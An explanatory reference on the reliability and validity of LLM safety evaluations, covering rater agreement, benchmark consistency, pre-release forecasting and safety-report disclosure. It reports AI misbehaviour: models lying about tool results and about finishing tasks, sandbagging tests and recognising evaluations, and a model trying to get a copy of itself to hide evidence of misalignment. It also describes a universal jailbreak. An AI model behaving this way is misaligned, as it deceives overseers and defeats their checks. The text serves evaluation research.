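A relative reliability coefficient leaves out errors that raise or lower all models' scores equally. It is enough for ranking models, but a claim that a model is below a 3% limit needs an absolute coefficient, which includes those errors, because a lenient rater could move every model's score below the limit.

| Prompts | Raters per response | Verdicts per model | Φ |
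|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.52 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 4 | 1,600 | 0.74 |

The item component is by far the largest, at 0.12, but averaging over 400 prompts already reduces its contribution to 0.0003, so doubling the number of prompts would help very little. The rater component of 0.0014 is not reduced because the test has only one rater, and this would keep Φ below 0.59 even with unlimited prompts. With 800 verdicts, the evaluators would gain more by having two raters score 400 responses each than by having one rater score 800.

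The table assumes that prompts are independent. If the item component had a correlation of 0.3 within groups of 10 prompts, Φ for 400 prompts and one rater would fall from 0.52 to about 0.43, and adding new requests would again be worthwhile.

Φ also depends on which models are in the study. If they differed half as much, with a component of 0.0010, the coefficient for the first design would be 0.35, although the test would estimate each model's rate as well as before. A developer with one model and a fixed limit should therefore look at the error itself. In the first design its square root is 0.043, so a model's observed rate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. With four raters, it would typically be off by between 2 and 3 points.

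Kishore uses simulated scores for 120 short texts by language learners to show the difference between repeating a run and changing the rater. One judge model with one set of instructions gave very consistent scores over five runs (alpha was at least 0.91), but Φ for a single score was only 0.67. Averaging five runs raised Φ to 0.71, while using four scores, from two judge models with two wordings of the instructions each, raised it to 0.84. The exact values follow from the variances Kishore put into the simulation, but they show how a developer could report excellent agreement between runs and have learned little about other raters.

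Evaluators may also treat a facet as fixed. If the claim is only about what one named panel of judges would decide, disagreement with judges outside the panel no longer counts as error. In Kishore's simulation, treating the panel as fixed raised Φ for the largest panel from 0.90 to 0.96. The developer may report the higher figure if it also narrows its claim to that panel.

Like kappa, these coefficients can't reveal an error that all the raters share. Kishore gave every judge model a preference for longer texts, and only a comparison with human scores exposed it.

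The developer in the invented example can't calculate any of this from its own data. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that one judge with one set of instructions provides no variation between raters, so no later calculation can separate the judge's errors from the differences between responses. The developer would need at least a second judge, and scores from other models, to estimate how much its 2% depends on the judge it chose.

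### Variation in real safety tests

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five benchmarks by combining every set of prompts with every scoring procedure, which gives some idea of the size of these effects. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when they changed only the scoring and 9.9 points when they changed only the prompts. Scoring mattered more than prompts for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the result suggestive.

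The 15.5-point figure doesn't measure a developer's own rater error, because under Kishore's rule the five procedures count as five tests, not five raters from one universe. Raters who share a rubric would presumably vary less. The figure is more relevant to a reader comparing the "unsafe" percentages in two companies' reports.

The rankings were stable for the safest and least safe models but not in the middle, where one model trained for finance moved across 9 of the 13 positions. A purchaser choosing between two mid-ranked models could find that either one ranks as safer, depending on the benchmark.

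*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to five models, four safety benchmarks and four harnesses. The generalizability coefficient for a single combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. An interval this wide is expected with only five models, and it means the score could be anywhere from worthless to very good. About 59% of the variance came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. The paper concludes that its data don't support using a combined safety index in deployment decisions.

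A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings (a coefficient of 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third. The tests may be noisy, or they may measure unrelated kinds of safety. The paper describes its data as consistent with the second explanation. Running each benchmark again with new prompts of the same kind would help show which explanation is right. If each benchmark reproduced its own ranking, the developer should treat the four as separate universes and report a separate rate and interval for each.

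## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Suppose the developer in the invented example repeats its test with new prompts, runs and raters and gets about 2% every time. Test writers still wrote all the prompts, while the claim is about users. The extrapolation inference is therefore a prediction, and the most direct way to check it is to compare the test result with the model's behaviour after release. Testing specialists call the result of such a comparison criterion evidence.

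### Why criterion evidence is rare

Evidence of how a model behaves in use becomes available only after the developer has decided to release it. Users' conversations are private, so outside researchers rarely see them. The worst harms are too rare to relate to a test score. Filters around the model also block some responses, so the harm that reaches users depends on more than the model.

Selection also makes it hard to check whether test scores predict behaviour in use. A developer never sees how a model it held back would have behaved in public, just as an employer never sees the work of applicants it rejected. If the developer releases only models with unsafe rates below 3%, those models may be too similar for their scores to show any relation to misuse, even if the test is good.

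Researchers therefore tend to compare tests with other tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), after controlling for general knowledge. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two measures partly overlap. Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that either test predicts behaviour in use, because two tests can give matching results and both differ from real use in the same way. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a way to compare models' safety without labelled data, but states that the method doesn't establish that a score reflects safety in, say, Norwegian public services. It leaves that to the team deploying the model.

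### Representative samples and stress tests

To predict behaviour in use, evaluators can take a representative sample of what users do, or they can attack the model as hard as possible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives both kinds of result for harassment. GPT-5.5 gave a disallowed response to 17.8% of a set of challenging prompts, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.056% of the model's responses in ordinary conversations would potentially break its harassment policy before any filtering. The first figure is over 300 times the second, but both could be right because they are based on different kinds of prompts.

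The same report describes a stress test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. A sample of earlier chats could hardly have contained that attack, because nobody had invented it yet. But the experts' success does not show how many users will try something similar.

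| Claim | Suitable evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.05% of ordinary responses will contain harassment | A representative sample of recent conversations | People may use the new model differently |
| The new model will produce less harassment than the old one | Both models' responses to the same representative sample | Week-to-week variation can hide a small change |
| A skilled attacker can get past the safeguards | One successful attack | The developer may have changed the safeguards since |
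| No attacker with a given budget can get past them | Many failed attacks by skilled people with at least that budget | A better attacker might succeed |

The third weakness is real. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the jailbreak, but AISI could not check that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

Evaluators should extrapolate from representative samples when the claim is about how often something happens, and from stress tests when a single successful attack could be disastrous. A release decision will usually need both, for different harms. The 400 prompts in the invented example aren't a representative sample of use, because the developer's staff wrote them, and they are a weak stress test, because nobody reworded them after the model refused.

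### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

Some rare criterion evidence comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
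3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate, self-harm, inventing facts and lying about tool results.

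Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. The first was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate stayed the same as for the previous model. The second was that they would also be more accurate than predictions based on OpenAI's challenging prompts. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses.

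| Comparison | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) | Challenging prompts: right in 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Direction of change, all comparable cases | Right in 20 of 27 | Challenging prompts: right in 16 of 27 |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, nine categories | Closer in 6 | Challenging prompts: closer in 3 |
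| Rates for GPT-5.4, 20 categories | Better in 11, but no better on the mean score | Assuming no change: better in 9 |

The first row is the most favourable to the method. Three of the six mistakes by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could only predict a tie. Without those three cases, the method is right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, which is a smaller advantage and is based on few cases.

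Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, and GPT-5.2's older rates correlate with them at about 0.87. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a developer can use the forecasts to predict what will change.

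### Why assuming no change did as well

The study scored each forecast by log-loss, the measure that the HarmBench audit used (lower is better):

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of responses in the sample and K is the number the grader flagged. Deployment simulation did not beat the assumption of no change on the mean of these scores (one-sided test, p-value = 0.66).

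Two large differences between the simulation and the old rates nearly cancelled out. The simulation predicted 127 cases of invented facts per 100,000 responses when there were 322, and the old rate of 268 was much closer. The simulation did better on lying about tools, predicting 198 cases when there were 207, while the old rate was only 65. Most of the remaining shortfall came from "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases when there were 35.2, which was too low by a factor of 21. The old rate of 11 was too low by a factor of 3.

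In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the rate after release than the old rate was. This is encouraging, but a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much, and selecting categories that changed biases the comparison against the old rate, which assumes no change.

The result against challenging prompts is also less firm than it looks (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues filed forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones in April, still without seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected an error that had weakened the challenging-prompts predictions, so they don't treat the final result as confirmatory. Their third hypothesis has better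 support, since the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. That conclusion assumes that the audit would detect any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people say different things to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond again in GPT-5.4's own conversations. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then:

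forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual)

The first ratio compares old conversations with new ones in the same simulation. The second compares the simulation with the real product, using conversations from the same source. The two errors can partly cancel. If the old conversations raise a rate by 50% and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be 75% of the true rate, which is closer than either error alone would put it.

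The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect a mismatch between their sampling software and the software used for real traffic, and they have since fixed it. If they are right, the next forecasts should be noticeably better, which anyone can check once OpenAI publishes them.

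Agents are harder to simulate, because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other systems that change as they work. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools' replies, with access to the original files and to records of past replies. They then showed a model one real and one simulated run and asked it which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no access to these files and records, and 49.5% of the time when it had full access. Random guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the simulated runs look real to a language model, but weaker evidence that agents misbehave at the same rate in simulated runs as in real ones.

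### Limits of the simulation

The ChatGPT sample left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, API use, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Someone planning a crime might well prefer one of those options, so the forecasts could be accurate for the sampled conversations but too low for the rest.

The same automated graders produced both the forecast and the outcome. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the two rates can match even though each is half the true rate. The study therefore shows how well the method predicts what the grader will flag. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but people would have to re-score samples from before and after release to show that the errors stayed the same.

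Random samples are also poor at finding rare, severe harms. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this would not help with dangers that arise only because the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

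Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This version also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but hardly enough to decide a release.

### Models that recognise a test

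A model that can detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). In either case, the test results might not predict the model's behaviour in use, even if the test prompts covered exactly what users ask.

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Formatting, such as exam-style questions, often made the tests recognisable. In 62% to 76% of samples from tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), the model also reasoned about how people were overseeing it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In the simulated deployments, every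 measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

These figures show that the model can recognise tests when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Recognition also doesn't always change behaviour. The paper cites experiments in which researchers directly altered models' awareness of being tested, and the effects on safety-relevant behaviour differed between models in size and direction.

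Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. It led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. In the main task, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of questions correctly. However, OpenAI reports that in 52% of samples with this incentive, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it thought it was in an alignment test, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive. In some samples, the model called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval".

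The model may have answered honestly because it doesn't sandbag, or because it recognised the test. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, it would still have got about 99% of those right. So the awareness it wrote down can't explain the whole result, though unwritten awareness might. The incentive seems to have revealed to the model that it was being tested, which will be hard to avoid in any test that needs an incentive.

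When a model writes less often about being tested, it may be recognising fewer tests or only mentioning them less. The trade publication Forkast reported that Apollo saw written awareness of testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a version of the earlier GPT-5.5. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might similarly become more concerned, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR says testing before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

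A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of Apollo's samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Awareness of being tested is a weak reason to discount that result, though a model might treat an obvious test as a game and behave worse than it would with real users.

### Harness and budget

Test results also depend on how much computation evaluators allow and on the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code they use to run the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness summarised earlier work as the task grew longer.

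AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* measured the effect of budget on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One of its tasks was an attack on a simulated company network in 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by as much as 59%, and the operator needed no special skill to get the improvement. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of levelling off:

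steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

On such a line, each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of steps, b. A model that completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15.9 with 100 million would complete about 22 with a billion if the trend continued. A report that stopped at 10 million would have given an accurate score for that budget but understated what the model could do with more tokens.

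If a model's score is still rising with inference compute when the test budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do in the test environment. But a safety case that relies on the model's inability to do something dangerous needs an upper bound. This problem may be getting worse. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models usually reach higher scores at large compute budgets, where they solve harder tasks, so a small fixed budget can increasingly understate capability. They recommend reporting capability as a curve over a range of budgets.

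The model can also change between test and release. AISI first tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A later version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, including one on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

Generous testing can also overstate risk in ordinary use. In many of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the model received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct. A hacker gets such feedback when a password works, but someone following instructions for a poison may not. AISI has switched off the providers' cyber safeguards in its tests to measure maximum capability, so those results don't measure what the public can obtain. Its simulated company networks lack active defenders. A score on them is a lower bound on what the model can do there, but not on its success against a well-defended company.

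Evaluators should match the test budget to the resources of the people the claim is about. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where possible. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. At that rate, one success would take at most about a billion tokens on average. Whether this is reassuring depends on what a billion tokens cost and who might pay for them.

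### Answers about scenarios and actions by agents

Some safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to how agents built from the same model behave. Evaluators who use the answers to judge safety in general have to assume that they predict what an agent with tools and memory would do, and that behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in others. The paper focuses on the first assumption and gives four reasons to doubt it.

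- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to work this out from an email buried among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- **Outputs.** The questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers. An agent builds its own plan out of many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
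- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts over many steps.
- **Internal processing.** The harness prompts the agent to plan, gives it a memory and keeps it working towards a goal.

The best evidence for the objection comes from studies that compare chat and agent behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

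Other evidence in the paper is less convincing because it shows that a harness can change what a model is able to do, but not that it can change what the model is inclined to do. For example, a better harness raised one model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and treats the question as open.

The objection matters less for a text chatbot, because its answer to a harmful request is the behaviour the claim is about. It would matter a great deal if the invented developer later gave its model a browser and an email account and kept citing the 2%. A questionnaire could still be an easy way to screen agents if someone had shown that models that give worse answers also act worse.

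### What the loss-of-control studies can support

Extrapolation is hardest for the claim that AI systems might escape human control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) appraised 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three of the researchers used the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to rate whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it, and generalised to real conditions, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

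No study got the top rating for generalising to real conditions. Many relied on artificial crises or strongly worded instructions, so the models may have been playing a role. The appraisal rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence on self-copying was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) tended to count against the property.

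That last verdict already looks dated, at least on models' ability to recognise tests. The appraisal covers models released up to mid-2025. GPT-5.2, released later that year, identified nearly all the conventional tests that Williams and colleagues showed it. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly because they were influential, which probably favours striking positive results. Even so, none of the positive findings was strong enough for a higher rating.

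The appraisal left out criterion evidence because there is no accepted standard to compare these tests with. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. Weak evidence would then reflect what researchers can safely do, and would not show that the danger is absent.

Milder versions of the same behaviour do occur in use, however, and could serve as a partial criterion. OpenAI monitored the use of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company and found cases in which, according to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If a test for deception predicts behaviour in use, models that do badly on it should produce more incidents like this per thousand hours of work. Several companies would probably have to pool their records to check this.

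### Evidence that would settle how far a test extrapolates

To test claims about how often a behaviour occurs, a developer could publish forecasts before each of its next several releases, using a method that it doesn't change afterwards. An outside group would then score the forecasts against real use, with people re-grading a sample from both periods. The group should also score a forecast of no change, since a test adds little if it predicts no better than last year's rates. It should report results separately for agents and for any traffic the developer normally leaves out.

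Stress tests need a different check. Evaluators could record how much time and skill each successful attack took, then see whether the models that were broken most quickly also had the most confirmed misuse. If a developer patches a weakness after the test, it would have to repeat the attack on the released version so that the test results and the misuse records cover the same model.

To measure the effect of a model's awareness of being tested, evaluators can run the same task in an obvious test format and in one that the model can't tell from real use. They can also suppress the model's internal signs of awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. If it behaves the same way throughout, the original result probably extrapolates to real use as far as awareness is concerned. A large difference would give a rough idea of how misleading the original test was. Evaluators can apply the same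 design to questionnaires by asking a model what it would do in a described scenario, putting an agent based on that model in a working copy of the scenario, and comparing the answer with the action.

The hypothetical developer could start with a limited trial. It would predict an unsafe rate of 2%, then have experts label the responses to 500 harmful requests from different users. If the prediction were right, the experts would find about 10 unsafe responses, and only rarely more than 17. If they found 30, the test would have understated the rate in use, and the developer would have to withdraw the prediction before offering the model to everyone else.

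## What a developer's safety report should disclose at minimum

The developer in the invented example could by now know a good deal about its 2% figure, including how often the judge is wrong and what the test left out. But if its safety report gives only a percentage and the words "safe to release", readers can't tell whether the evaluation was careful.

### What standards and laws ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

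| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How well human graders agreed, or whether anyone checked an automated grader |
| Model elicitation (how evaluators got the model to do its best) | 3 | The exact version of the model tested |
| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
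| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts do on the test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version. For human graders, the report must at least state whether agreement was high, and full credit requires a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. For an automated grader, the report must at least state whether anyone compared it with experts or with another automated grader. Full credit requires a statistic or, if the developer made no comparison, a brief explanation of why.

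That exception makes sense for a standard that grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the evaluation behind it is badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to assess whether a model is safe. Accepting a Spearman correlation as evidence of agreement is more doubtful, since the scores of a consistently lenient judge can still correlate perfectly with the experts' scores.

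NIST released a draft of broader guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices are voluntary and cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's comment on the draft says that, under its reporting practices, evaluators should quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for each item as well as the total. The draft treats releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers also want reports to include the variation between runs and the worst outcomes.

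The draft still seems to be the current version. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, cited this version in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which appeared in November, introduces a separate draft on how much AI improves what people can do. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and record any change they make to a rubric after seeing early results.

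*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives a shorter minimum list: the purpose of the test, the method, the system tested, the limitations (with statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. The post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. Results for each question would help, because comparing two models question by question on the same test can show a clear difference even when their intervals overlap.

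None of these documents quite fits the invented test. STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, NIST's draft focuses on capabilities, and the network's guidance excludes refusal tests. A developer can use most of their practices but has to decide for itself how to report a rate of unsafe responses.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to report agreement statistics, error rates or uncertainty intervals. Most fraud and harassment would also fall well short of its definition of catastrophic risk.

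The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (roughly, whether a result is correct for the conditions of the test), external validity (whether it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. However, developers send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish at most a summary, so the public could see almost none of the evidence described in this section even if the regulator receives all of it.

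### What three developers disclosed in spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available at the time. Of the 23 criteria the paper counts, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven, even partly.

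These totals combine the best example of each practice from all three reports, so they make each report look better than it was. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, so an outsider might read its wording differently. They took sensible precautions: two of them assessed most of the tests independently, the group settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. They accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their assessments.

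The comparison includes an example of how an omitted detail can change what a result seems to mean. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at this kind of work. SecureBio recommends a much harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

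Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been about as high as the easier format allowed. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, it would have been risky to conclude from the 59% alone that there was no improvement. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. A report should state a test's format and explain how it could affect the comparison.

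Comparisons with people need the same care. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the virology comparison was unfair to the experts, because they had taken the harder version of the test while Gemini had taken the multiple-choice version.

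None of the three reports included a sample question. This omission matters most for private tests, such as the 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report. A reader can't tell whether those questions tested the model's recall of facts or its ability to plan, which would have very different implications for risk.

The reports also lacked a clear statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how it would combine the results. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole, since nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves. They propose that developers publish an indicative set of worrying results in advance and be free to revise it later. This is a weak commitment, but it would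 let readers see the revision.

### Evidence from later reports

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some later documents are clearer about which system evaluators tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most usage, and capabilities at the highest.

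OpenAI's choice to test at the lowest setting is reasonable for estimating how often ordinary users get unsafe responses. Because the company states the setting, readers can also see what the test leaves out. Someone seeking help with a crime can choose a higher setting, and the reported refusal rate doesn't show how often the model would refuse there. OpenAI could fill this gap by running the same prompts at both settings.

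SecureBio gives similar detail about its own tests of GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on tests of expert knowledge, and its results on agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive. A developer can no longer use those knowledge tests to argue that such a model is less capable than an expert, so it needs other evidence, which its report should state.

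For AI benchmarks in general, disclosure still looks poor. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of benchmark results, finds that 78% of them leave out at least one detail of the setup, most often the limit on output length. Most of these benchmarks are not safety tests, so the figure is only a rough guide for safety reports. Someone would have to apply STREAM to the safety reports of late 2026 to find out whether the seven criteria are still missing. Counting how many of those reports include their judges' error rates would be particularly useful.

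### A proposed minimum

The minimum below is this reference's proposal, not an existing standard. It applies to any test result a developer uses to support a safety claim. If a safety report omits any item, readers cannot check one of the inferences behind the claim.

For scoring, the most useful addition is the raw counts used to measure agreement. Readers can use them to calculate whichever statistic they prefer and to check whether kappa is low only because unsafe responses were rare.

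A developer needs to report the judge's errors separately for each kind of harm. Suppose the 40 requests in the example are divided equally among fraud, harassment, cybercrime and weapons, so each category has 100 prompts. Suppose also that, of the 10 responses the experts judged unsafe, five come from one fraud request, three from one harassment request and two from one cybercrime request.

| Category | Flagged by the judge | Unsafe according to experts | Unsafe and flagged |
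|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Harassment | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Cybercrime | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 6 |

With the judge alone, the developer would have reported no failures on cybercrime. The judge's overall sensitivity of 0.60 would not have revealed the problem either. Two missed responses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a good reason to check how the judge handles code. There were no unsafe responses on weapons, so whether the judge would catch one is unknown. The developer could test this by adding some unsafe weapons responses to the set the judge grades.

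People should also read some of the raw responses. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer home buyers towards particular areas because of race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual checks found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that the evaluation would break if the provider withdrew the model used as a judge, so a report should identify the judge's exact version and state what the developer will do if that version disappears.

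To judge reliability, readers need the number of separate requests as well as the number of prompts. Because the failures are concentrated in three requests, results for prompts based on the same request correlate at about 0.3. This makes the 95% interval around the experts' 2.5% about 0.8% to 7.4%. If the developer wrongly treated the prompts as independent, it would report a narrower interval of 1.4% to 4.5%.

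The table gives the full minimum, with the entries that the invented developer could publish.

| Evidence | What to disclose | What readers can't check without it | Entry for the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Rubric | Whether "unsafe" means what they assume | Unsafe if the response gives usable help with the harmful request; full rubric attached |
| Scoring | Type and number of raters | Whether the raters were qualified and independent | One automated judge, with its version; two paid annotators; three specialists for disputes |
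| Scoring | Full agreement counts | Whether agreement is high only because unsafe responses are rare | Both annotators safe: 376. Both unsafe: 4. Only the first unsafe: 12. Only the second unsafe: 8 |
| Scoring | Judge's errors by category | Whether the judge misses the worst harms | Missed 1 of 5 for fraud, 1 of 3 for harassment and 2 of 2 for cybercrime; 2 false alarms, both for harassment; unknown for weapons |
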